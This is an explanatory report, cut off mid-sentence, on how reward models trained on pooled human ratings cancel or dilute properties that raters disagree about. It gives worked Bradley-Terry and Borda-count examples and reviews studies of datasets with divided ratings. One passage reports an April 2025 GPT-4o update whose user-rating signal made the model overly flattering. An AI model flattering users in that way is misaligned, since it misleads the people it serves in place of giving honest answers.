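# Output properties that a reward model learns to ignore because its raters disagree

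## What a reward model learns from pooled ratings

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns one number, the answer's score. Companies that build language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use this score as a stand-in for human judgment. They ask people, called raters, to compare pairs of answers, fit the reward model to the comparisons, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it is used because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it formally.

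Developers usually pool all raters' choices into one dataset, and the reward model receives no information about who made which choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this treats raters as interchangeable and any conflict between them as noise around a shared truth. The method has done well on tasks where raters largely agree. But raters can also want opposite things from the same property of an answer, meaning any aspect that one can describe, such as its length, a refusal or a quotation from scripture. Their choices may then offset each other, which is called cancellation, and the reward model ends up scoring the property as if nobody cared about it.

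### One pair of answers

Suppose a user writes that her mother has dementia and keeps asking where her husband is, though he died two years ago. Does the daughter have to tell her mother the truth every time?

Suppose a developer has two candidate answers to this question. Both discuss the mother's renewed grief each time she is told and the daughter's discomfort at lying to a parent. Answer A ends with the verdict that the daughter does not have to tell her mother and that gently changing the subject is kinder. Answer B ends by saying that only the family can weigh these things. The answers are a minimal pair, meaning that they differ, as nearly as possible, in only one property. Suppose also that half the raters want a verdict here because they think someone who asks for help deserves a straight reply, while the other half want the chatbot to withhold one because they think it has no business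 settling a family's moral questions.

When a rater chooses between two answers, the training record contains only the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It omits the rater's reasons and the strength of the preference. Some disagreement between raters can be lost before this record is made. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects collect several opinions on a pair and keep only the majority's choice, so a split of 51 to 49 produces the same training record as a split of 100 to 0.

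### Scores, odds and weights

To turn the records into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability: σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the two answers score the same, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%; two points ahead, 88%; one point behind, 27%. The gap between the scores equals the log-odds of a choice for A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a rater picks A to the probability that the rater picks B. Odds of three to one give a gap of about 1.1, and even odds give a gap of zero. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in their survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, only gaps matter, so adding ten points to every score would change no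 prediction.

Training assigns each record a penalty of log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer is two points ahead, and 2.13 when it is two points behind. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum of the penalties. If 75 out of 100 raters pick answer A over answer B, and nothing else in the data affects their scores, the sum is smallest when A scores 1.1 points above B, which reproduces the raters' three-to-one odds. If the raters split evenly, the sum is smallest when the scores are equal.

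So far the scores belong to whole answers. To talk about properties it helps to write an answer's score as a sum:

r(answer) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is 1 if the answer has a given property and 0 if it does not, and each w is how much that property raises or lowers the score. Subtracting one answer's score from another's cancels the properties they share. The two dementia answers differ only in the closing sentence, so the gap between A's score and B's is the weight of giving a verdict, in log-odds. With the raters split evenly between the two answers, that weight is zero.

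A real reward model is a large neural network and contains no such list. The effect of a verdict on its score may depend on the question and on the rest of the answer. It could well reward a verdict on whether slavery was wrong but not one on the dementia question. The sum is an auditor's description of the network, and a weight is meaningful only for a stated kind of question.

### From the score to the language model

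In the last step, the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model before this training. According to Raheja and Pochhi's formula, if training reaches its optimum, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the size of the penalty.

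The multiplication can turn small gaps into large changes. Suppose the raters slightly prefer answer A, which gives the verdict, by 55 to 45, a reward gap of 0.2, and the reference model writes A 20% of the time and answer B 80%. The trained model writes A about 65% of the time with β at 0.1, and about 93% with β at 0.05. This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that errors in combining people's preferences can look minor in the reward model and grow during later training. A gap of zero multiplies the probabilities of both answers by the same factor, leaving their proportions unchanged.

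Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. DPO still assumes the Bradley-Terry rule, but it uses as the score the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. Pooled choices can therefore offset each other in DPO as they can in a reward model.

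### Five ways to get a weight of zero

An auditor who finds that giving a verdict has no effect on the score has five possible explanations to consider.

1. Raters are indifferent. They would as soon have a verdict as not, and they choose on other grounds.
2. Raters want opposite things. Half of them pick the answer because of its verdict and half reject it for the same reason.
3. The training pairs never differed in the property. If both candidates always withhold a verdict, the verdict drops out of every gap, and the data place no constraint on its weight, which may stay at zero or drift anywhere. This is less far-fetched than it sounds. Developers typically sample the candidates from a language model, and Halpern and colleagues describe how such samples bunch around a few kinds of content and style.
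4. Raters did not notice the property, or answered at random. The verdict is one sentence at the end of a long answer, and a rater with forty more pairs to do may never reach it.
5. The reward model cannot represent the property. If the software cuts long answers short before scoring them, for instance, the closing sentence is gone.

The rest of this report concerns opposition, which differs from the other four cases in what a developer can do about it. If raters are indifferent to a property, the reward model is right to ignore it. If the pairs never differed in that property, the raters were careless, or the model is too weak, the developer needs better data or a better model. But if raters want opposite things, collecting ten times as many ratings from the same people would only make the model ignore the property more consistently.

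The reward alone does not show which explanation holds. A hundred indifferent raters who choose more or less at random on the dementia pair will produce about the same records as fifty who insist on a verdict and fifty who object to one, so the fitted weight and the average penalty will be the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires other evidence, such as the identity of the raters, their answers to other questions, or direct tests of the model. Even the raw choices may not be enough. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that anonymous choices between two answers cannot be used to identify which types of rater made them, and that one needs rankings of three or more answers.

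*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model. This includes who the rater is, random lapses, facts that only the rater can see, and the rater's instructions. Because instructions can differ, even one rater can give opposing ratings. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters compared one set of answers for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Someone who follows both instructions will reward a frank answer to a dangerous question in the first set and mark it down in the second, and a reward model trained on the combined data has no record of which instruction applied.

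Disagreement among raters does not always reduce a property's weight to zero. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, and the students who depend on it lose out. If 80% of raters always reject that content and 20% always choose it, its weight is about −1.4. The minority is outvoted, but an auditor can see the resulting penalty in the score. The preferences cancel only when the two sides are nearly balanced, and then the score shows no sign of either preference.

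### How much of post-training still rests on raters

All of this concerns reward models that developers fit to human choices. These models are now one of several tools used in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on huge amounts of text into a usable assistant.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models and an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI first trains on answers written by people or existing AI systems. It then applies reinforcement learning with many reward signals at once, for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written Model Spec, and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and it began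 withdrawing the update within days. Button presses are pooled ratings too. Here they seem to have added up instead of cancelling, since users tend to like agreeable answers, but the episode suggests that a rating signal can matter even as a minor part of the reward. Mixed rewards also matter for audits, because a property with no weight in the ratings may still get some from the Model Spec or the safety signal.

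Later documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe human input continuing alongside more automatic grading. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among its training data, and its card for GPT-6 Astra attributes part of that model's better alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data as part of post-training, alongside reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving, where software can often check whether an answer is right. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who still do "preference selection", as well as reinforcement learning graders that may be language models or fixed rules.

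Anthropic has gone a good way towards replacing raters' choices with written principles. In its January 2026 announcement of a new constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic explains that Claude uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. For the dementia question, this means that a model ranks the verdict against the open ending by consulting the document, so the ranking doesn't depend on raters who disagree. An auditor can at least read the document, but the disagreement remains. Halpern and colleagues argue that a constitution also combines people's views about principles, and that somebody must still use discretion where the principles conflict.

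AI judges can also reintroduce raters' disagreements. *C2* (2026) reports that researchers have recently turned to rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer, as a source of reward on open-ended tasks. Most of these rubrics come from human annotators or commercial models. Other researchers also train the rubric writer. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the criteria, a second uses them to judge two answers, and both earn reward when the judge's pick matches the human one. If raters split evenly over verdicts, a criterion such as "gives a clear verdict" would match the human choice only half the time, so this training would probably do nothing to keep it in the rubric. The rubric writer in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026)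 earns reward for matching human choices between research reports, for correct format, and for quality as rated by an AI judge. Only the first of these rewards comes directly from human comparisons.

Neither OpenAI's 2025 account nor Anthropic's announcement gives proportions, so nobody outside the companies can say what share of a current model's behaviour comes from pooled ratings. The share surely varies with the task. In mathematics and programming, much of the reward can come from automatic checks, such as proof checkers, which don't depend on raters who might disagree. No automatic check exists for what to tell a mother with dementia, so the reward has to come from raters, users, a judge that may have learned from either, or a text that somebody wrote.

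## When opposite preferences cancel and when they do not

When two groups of raters have opposite preferences about a property, the reward model may give that property zero weight, but more often the weight is smaller than any rater's own. For a single pair of answers, the result depends on how large each group is and how strong its preference is.

### The pooled weight

Take the two dementia answers again, identical except that one ends with a verdict. Suppose a share p of the raters likes verdicts and gives them a weight of +a, while the rest give them a weight of −b. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry rule with their own weight, so those who like verdicts pick the answer with the verdict with probability σ(a), and the others pick it with probability σ(−b). The rule allows for some inconsistency, so a rater with a weight of +2 still picks the open ending about one time in eight.

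The training records mix all these choices together. The verdict's overall win rate is therefore an average of the raters' individual probabilities, which is also how Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, define pooled preferences. Training then sets the gap between the two scores to the log-odds of that win rate. Writing logit(q) for ln(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of a probability q, this gives:

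pooled weight = logit[pσ(a) + (1 − p)σ(−b)]

Training averages the probabilities and then converts the average to log-odds. Averaging the weights instead would give pa − (1 − p)b, which is usually a different number and can have the opposite sign.

| Raters | Verdict's win rate | Pooled weight | Average weight | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split: 50% at +2, 50% at −2 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
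| Uneven split: 60% at +2, 40% at −2 | 57.6% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Mild majority: 80% at +0.5, 20% at −4.6 | 50% | 0 | −0.52 | 2.0 |

The even split is the standard example of cancellation. With the uneven split, the pooled weight of 0.31 represents a slight liking for verdicts that no individual rater has, because every rater's weight has size 2.

In the mild-majority case, four raters in five like verdicts a little and pick them 62% of the time, while the fifth detests them and rejects them 99% of the time. Their combined choices split evenly, so the reward model learns a weight of zero, even though one group is four times the size of the other and the raters' average weight is clearly negative. The spread is about 2 in every row, so an auditor can't tell from the amount of disagreement whether the raters' preferences cancel.

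### Numbers and strength

Setting the pooled weight to zero and rearranging gives the exact condition for cancellation:

p(σ(a) − ½) = (1 − p)(σ(b) − ½)

Opposite preferences cancel when the two groups have equal influence, which is a group's size multiplied by how far its choice rate is from 50%. Groups of equal size therefore cancel only if their preferences are equally strong. If half the raters give a property a log-odds weight of +2 and the other half give it −1, the pooled weight is 0.30.

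However strongly a group's members feel, the rate at which they pick the verdict can't differ from 50% by more than 50 percentage points, so a minority can't always cancel a majority's preference. If a share p of raters likes verdicts, and p is more than half, the others can cancel that preference only if the majority's weight is below −ln(2p − 1). That limit is 1.61 for a majority of 60%, 0.51 for 80% and 0.22 for 90%. In the uneven split above, the majority's weight of 2 is over the limit, so the verdict would keep a positive weight even if the other 40% never picked it. The mild majority's weight of 0.5 is just under its limit of 0.51. Its opponents, at −4.6, already reject the verdict almost every time, so doubling their dislike would change almost nothing.

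Exact cancellation therefore requires a coincidence, while dilution happens whenever raters differ in their weights and the pooled weight isn't zero. It can happen without two distinct camps. If the weights follow a bell curve with an average of 1, the pooled weight is about 0.6 when the spread is 2 and about 0.4 when the spread is 4. It can also happen when all raters prefer the same direction. If half have a weight of +1 and half have a weight of +3, the pooled weight is 1.67, which is below their average of 2.

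Collecting more ratings does not fix this. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) simulated raters with varying preferences between two options and computed the pooled Bradley-Terry estimate from their choices. As the number of choices grew, the error fell at first and then levelled off, because the estimate was converging on the wrong value.

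They also tried real data, in which 98 people chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The pooled estimate of how people trade off amount against delay pointed within about seven degrees of the average of their individual estimates. Pooling may well be harmless for this question, since nearly everyone wants more money sooner. But the comparison covered only the direction of the estimate, meaning the balance between the two considerations, so it would not have shown whether pooling had shrunk both weights by the same factor.

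### Opposition and unequal concern

The pooled weight can also be small when a property matters to some raters and the rest are indifferent. Suppose an answer about a common painkiller includes a warning about a rare interaction with another drug. Raters who take the interacting drug give the warning a weight of +2, and the others give it a weight of zero and choose at random. The pooled weight is 0.80 if half the raters take the interacting drug, 0.15 if 10% do, and 0.015 if 1% do.

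Indifferent raters pull the weight towards zero but never to zero or past it, because they choose each answer equally often. The warning keeps a positive weight, so its effect is diluted but not cancelled. In a finite dataset, dilution and cancellation may be hard to tell apart. Distinguishing the 10% case from an even split by two standard errors takes roughly 700 comparisons of such pairs, and the 1% case takes roughly 69,000. More ratings would eventually reveal a diluted preference, but not one cancelled by balanced opposition.

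The assumption that the other raters are truly indifferent can easily fail, though. Suppose 10% of raters want the warning at +2, and the other 90% find it slightly tedious, with a weight of −0.17. Those in the majority pick the shorter answer 54% of the time, and most of them would probably say they don't care, but their slight dislike is enough to bring the pooled weight to zero. When a property matters to a small group, an auditor should therefore be slow to classify the majority as indifferent, because even a faint dislike, perhaps only of the extra length, can cancel a strong need.

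### What majority votes change

Many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, which changes the pooled weight. If three raters are drawn independently for each pair and each picks the verdict with probability q, the majority picks it with probability 3q² − 2q³. For the uneven split, q is 57.6% and the majority picks the verdict 61.3% of the time, which raises the pooled weight from 0.31 to about 0.46. With five raters, the pooled weight is 0.58.

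Majority voting raises the diluted weight, but the weight keeps growing as more raters judge each pair. With 101 raters per pair it would be about 2.7, which is larger than any individual rater's weight. Majority voting amplifies whichever way the pooled choices lean, regardless of how much raters care. If q is exactly one half, the majority is also evenly split between the two outcomes, so the weight is still zero.

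Opposite preferences cancel here only if raters are drawn independently for each pair. Suppose the population is evenly split between weights of +2 and −2 on verdicts, but the same three people label every pair. If two of them like verdicts and one dislikes them, the verdict gets a weight of about +1.4, and with the opposite panel it gets about −1.4. The preferences no longer cancel, but only because the choice of one panel member determined the result for everybody.

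### Many answers and the Borda count

A reward model has to score many possible answers to a question, and raters compare those answers in many different pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on the raters' pooled choices ranks the answers in order of their Borda counts. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters choose it over the other candidate answers. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda's eighteenth-century voting rule, which gives a candidate a point for each rival that a voter ranks lower.

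The proof uses the fact that, when training has finished, no small change to any one score can reduce the total penalty. Each answer's average predicted win rate must then equal its average win rate in the records. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so an answer that won more often must end up with a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also cover training with a small extra penalty on large scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. With only two answers, the Borda count is the win rate, and the theorem agrees with the pooled-weight formula.

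The Borda count can also be read as the average of an answer's percentile positions in the raters' own rankings. A rater can't place an answer higher than first, so very strong feelings count for little more than fairly strong ones. An answer that half the raters put first and the other half put last gets the same score as one that everyone ranks in the middle. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the rule favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and they note the old complaint that it rewards blandness.

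Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem with a simulation in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Every rater valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. For options of 0.8 or above, half the raters valued them at double the number and half at zero, so these options still had the highest average value. But their Borda counts work out at only 0.45 to 0.55, while an undisputed option at 0.79 gets 0.89. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda counts and differed from the averages.

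Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled training ranks answers by their average value if raters' deviations from that average are independent from answer to answer and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. A divisive property violates that condition because raters' opinions vary more on answers that have it than on answers that lack it.

#### A minority outvoted

In the college-admissions chatbot example, a minority can lose out even though opposite preferences do not cancel. Information about the Pell Grant is a small inconvenience to well-off customers, but it may decide whether students from low-income families can afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving the information has the higher average value but the lower Borda count. In their model, raters always choose the answer they like better, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong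 one. A well-off majority of 80% therefore produces a weight as low as −1.4.

If raters choose less consistently when they care less, as the Bradley-Terry rule assumes, the outcome depends on how mild the majority's dislike is. Suppose the low-income students have a weight of +4.6. If the well-off customers have a weight of −1, the pooled weight is −0.35, so the minority is outvoted even though the average weight is slightly positive, at +0.12. If the well-off customers have a weight of −0.5, the preferences cancel, as in the table's mild majority case but with the signs reversed.

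Students using a chatbot for college applicants may not notice much difference between a reward model that gives mentions of financial aid a weight near zero and one that gives them a negative weight, but only the negative weight would prompt an auditor to ask why those answers are marked down.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a lower bound on the worst-case ratio between the average liking for the best available answer and that for the Borda winner. The bound applies when there are at least three answers and liking runs from 0 to 1. If raters pick an answer they fully like over one they don't like at all 88% of the time, the paper's formula implies that the best answer can be at least 1.45 times as well liked as the winner. If they choose almost without error, the factor can reach 8. These are constructed worst cases, and the result does not show how often real ratings come close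 to them.

#### How the other candidates move the weight

Under the Borda count, a property's weight also depends on which other answers were in the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example whose numbers fit the dementia question well enough. Suppose the answers are a firm verdict, a gentle hint and a list of support groups. The verdict has a value of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. The hint has a value of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the rest, and the list has a value of 2 for everyone. Raters always pick what they value more. The verdict has by far the highest average value and beats both the hint and the list by 60 to 40. But the hint beats the list by 90 to 10, so it wins 65% of its comparisons overall, while the verdict wins only 60%.

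If raters had compared only the verdict and the hint, the verdict would score 0.41 higher than the hint. With the list included, it scores about 0.15 lower. Adding a paraphrase of the hint, which raters choose over the original half the time, lowers the hint's overall win rate to 60%, and the verdict and the hint tie. Adding a second paraphrase puts the verdict ahead, even though the raters' opinions are the same in every case. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a known weakness of the Borda count. It is especially a problem for language models because their sampled answers tend to repeat the same few ideas in different words.

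Majority voting changes this ranking too. Halpern and colleagues explain that, if the labels record only which answer the majority prefers, training ranks answers by how many head-to-head comparisons they win. A majority prefers the verdict to each of the other two answers, so it ranks first. With three independent raters per pair, the hint would still rank above the verdict, but five would be enough to reverse their order.

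Preferences can cancel even when raters are not evenly split on any pair. Dong and colleagues consider three answers in a circle, where each beats the next by two to one. This can happen with three equal groups of raters who rank the answers differently: verdict, hint, list; hint, list, verdict; and list, verdict, hint. Each answer wins half its comparisons overall, so the reward model gives all three the same score. An auditor who looked at the raw choices between verdict and hint would still find a clear preference for verdict, with log-odds of 0.69.

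The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer, whereas a real network uses the same parameters to score all of them. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, for reward models that are weighted sums of fixed features, training can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. The Borda count is therefore a guide to the direction in which pooled training pushes scores, but a particular reward model may score answers differently, so how trained models score divisive answers has to be measured.

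### What prevents cancellation

The simplest reason opposite preferences don't cancel is that one group outweighs the other. If one group is much larger, or nearly as large and much more consistent, the pooled weight has the same sign as that group's preference. Equally strong opposite preferences can also survive when the question reveals who is likely to be rating.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings in HH-RLHF conflicted less than one would expect. Most questions in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, while most in the helpfulness set were ordinary requests, so reward models trained on both sets could recognise the type of question and apply the matching standard. To create the conflict they wanted to study, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite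 instruction.

The same formula applies here if p is the share of raters on one type of question. Suppose the raters are evenly divided overall, at +2 and −2, but those who like verdicts supply 90% of the ratings on medical questions and 10% of those on family questions. The verdict then gets a weight of about +1.4 on medical questions and −1.4 on family questions. An auditor who averages over both types will find zero and may report that the preferences cancel, even though a verdict strongly affects the reward on each type.

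This kind of sorting is likely wherever users write their own questions and rate the answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about more specialised topics than other people and prefer more technical answers. The reward model learns the experts' preferences on their own questions, but its training data contains little evidence of what a layperson asking the same questions would want.

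One experiment on the relabelled HH-RLHF data varied how often the rater's objective matched the type of question. The reward models received the rater's objective as an input. Even so, when objective and question type always matched in training, accuracy was high on new matching pairs but just under 55% on mismatched pairs, little better than guessing. Accuracy on mismatched pairs improved as the training data included more of them. So when raters with different objectives ask different types of question, their preferences do not cancel, but the reward for each type comes from the people who tend to ask it.

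A divisive property can also get a nonzero weight when it occurs together with a property that all raters like. Suppose answers with a verdict are always better organised, and every rater gives good organisation a weight of +1. If raters are evenly split between +2 and −2 on verdicts, their combined weights for the two properties are +3 and −1, and the pooled weight is 0.45. The data don't show how to divide that weight between the two properties, so a reward model may assign some of it to verdicts, even though raters are evenly split on them. The disagreement also cuts the weight on good organisation, which every rater likes, by more than half.

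Output properties can be correlated in real data. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored by an AI judge, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a correlation of 0.63 between how truthful an answer is and how well it follows instructions. They built training sets with different correlations between the two properties and labelled every pair by a fixed rule that gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. With a correlation of 0.6, close to that in UltraFeedback, the reward model predicted 67.8% of choices correctly on new pairs of the same kind, but only 59.7% on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The labels contained no disagreement, yet the model still did not reliably separate the effects of the two properties. A positive weight for a divisive property is therefore weak evidence that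 raters, on balance, want it, since the weight may come from a correlated property.

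## How trained reward models score answers that divide raters

Using real ratings, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that their reward models favoured one of two answers about as firmly when raters had split as when they had agreed. If opposite preferences cancelled, one might instead expect nearly equal scores for two answers that divided raters.

This is mostly consistent with the previous section, though it seems to contradict it. Two answers that divide raters usually differ in many properties at once, and the raters may have opposite preferences about only one of those properties, or about none.

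### Two datasets that kept every rater's choice

Public preference datasets have usually included only one label per pair, either because one person rated the pair or because the publisher merged several ratings. Zhang and colleagues released the individual ratings behind two such datasets.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four people from a pool of 189 rated each pair. Each rater either called a tie or picked the better answer and said whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each rated by three to five of roughly 1,000 US crowdworkers, who scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between the two scores as the preference, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant. They also restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which HelpSteer2's publishers had dropped.

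A pair counted as divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

A three-to-one split among raters is enough to meet this definition. If 80% of all possible raters would pick answer A, four raters chosen at random will disagree 59% of the time, and if 90% would pick it, they will disagree 34% of the time. If only 60% would pick it, four raters will still be unanimous about 16% of the time. So "divided" is only a rough guide to how evenly a larger population would split.

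### What the raters disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would assign the same causes. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
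|---|---|---|
| Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format: paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task: the request has several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems and stories | 14% | 22% |
| Errors that some raters missed or forgave | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity: how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals that decline in different ways | 20% | 0% |
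| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the model claims it is able to do | 4% | 4% |

The columns add up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. Much of the disagreement is about style. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Other disagreements depend on what the user meant. Asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one model described itself in prose and the other printed a command prompt. Refusals are a much more common cause in MultiPref than in HelpSteer2, partly because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

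Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from personal preference, not carelessness. It is therefore plausible that raters have opposing preferences, but the table doesn't show that the two sides balance. They probably don't for verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement, because the researchers cite earlier work showing that raters as a whole lean towards longer answers. The reward model is therefore likely to give length a positive weight, though a smaller one than if raters agreed. The list also has no entry for moral, political or religious content. Raters may rarely have disagreed about it, or few prompts may have involved it.

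### Firm scores on divided pairs

For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of a Bradley-Terry reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one on the majority's choice for each pair of answers and the other on every rater's choice as a separate record. They then scored about 500 new pairs and used the scores to compute the probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and can't be lower.

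| Type of test pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Divided | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |

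Majority labels partly explain why the models score divided pairs so firmly, since they record a three-to-one split as if it were unanimous. But training on all labels lowered the figures for both agreed and divided pairs, and on MultiPref the two figures ended up within a percentage point of each other. On HelpSteer2, divided pairs got slightly smaller score gaps than agreed pairs. Pairs with significant preferences on both sides got larger gaps than divided pairs in general, probably because answers that provoke strong reactions differ more in every respect.

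The researchers also tested whether a small gap between two answers' scores predicts that raters will disagree. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Their own single-score models got between 0.44 and 0.49. Two larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model got 0.49, and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron got 0.40, so its gap was usually larger on the divided pair. All of these models correctly predicted individual raters' choices 64% to 68% of the time, so they had learned something about what raters like. Distributional reward models in the same study identified divided pairs better than chance, which suggests that the text of the answers contains clues to the division that a single score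 doesn't capture.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) found a related weakness in a popular open reward model. Three people looked at 150 pairs of answers and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the question had one correct answer, but only at 0.57 when it had several. The average error was also larger for questions with several correct answers, at 26 percentage points against 16, which suggests that the correlation isn't lower only because estimates for those questions bunch together around five out of ten. The test is small, and the estimates are guesses about other people, but the results are consistent with those of Zhang and colleagues.

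These scores are less decisive than they may look. A prediction of 66% implies that about one rater in three would dissent, which is reasonable for a pair that split four raters three to one. But the MultiPref model trained on all labels also predicted about one dissenter in three on pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice. Its main failing is that it predicts similar dissent on both kinds of pair.

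### How cancellation can leave a firm score

A property to which a reward model gives no weight can't narrow the gap between its scores for two answers. Suppose all raters give clear organisation a weight of +2, while half give a verdict +2 and the other half −2, and they compare a well-organised answer with a muddled one. If both answers give a verdict, or neither does, 88% of raters pick the well-organised answer. If only one does, whichever it is, the two preferences cancel out for half the raters, who choose evenly. The other half pick the well-organised answer 98% of the time, which makes 74% overall. A panel of four would split on 40% of pairs where the answers match on giving a verdict and 69% of pairs where they differ.

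The best-fitting reward model gives the verdict a weight of zero, so the score gap between two answers is the same whether their verdicts match or differ. If both kinds of pair are equally common in training, the gap settles at about 1.46, which predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer 81% of the time. That is too low when the verdicts match and too high when they differ. A single score per answer can't show that half the raters love a feature and half hate it.

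In this example, the size of the gap between two answers' scores does no better than chance at identifying pairs that divide raters, because the raters' opposite preferences have cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues' results are therefore what one would expect if raters' opposite preferences over some properties had cancelled out while other properties still separated the answers.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

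There are several other reasons to expect this. The simplest is that many pairs that divide raters still have a real majority. If three-quarters of the population prefers an answer, a good reward model should favour it, and the property that divides the raters may have kept much of its weight.

Random error in the scores also raises measured firmness, because the figures always refer to the answer the model favours. If every true gap were zero and the model's gaps were random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the average would still be about 68%. Such errors can arise when a network learns accidental patterns in individual raters' labels. Zhang and colleagues limited this overfitting by keeping the version of each model that did best during training, and they tested on new pairs, but neither step removes it entirely. As a rough check, tied pairs on MultiPref averaged 58% with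 all labels, against 66% for divided pairs. If random error is about as large on both, it can't explain all of the firmness on divided pairs. On HelpSteer2 the difference is smaller, at 63% against 68%, so error could explain more.

Raters can also prefer different answers even when they like and dislike the same properties. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge picked an overall winner and separately compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. The researchers excluded two judges whose comparisons depended heavily on which answer came first. Among the other 19, judges who chose different winners still agreed 86% of the time about which answer had more of an attribute. In one case, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found plan B more specific, and the 18 who gave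 consistent replies on insight all found plan A more insightful.

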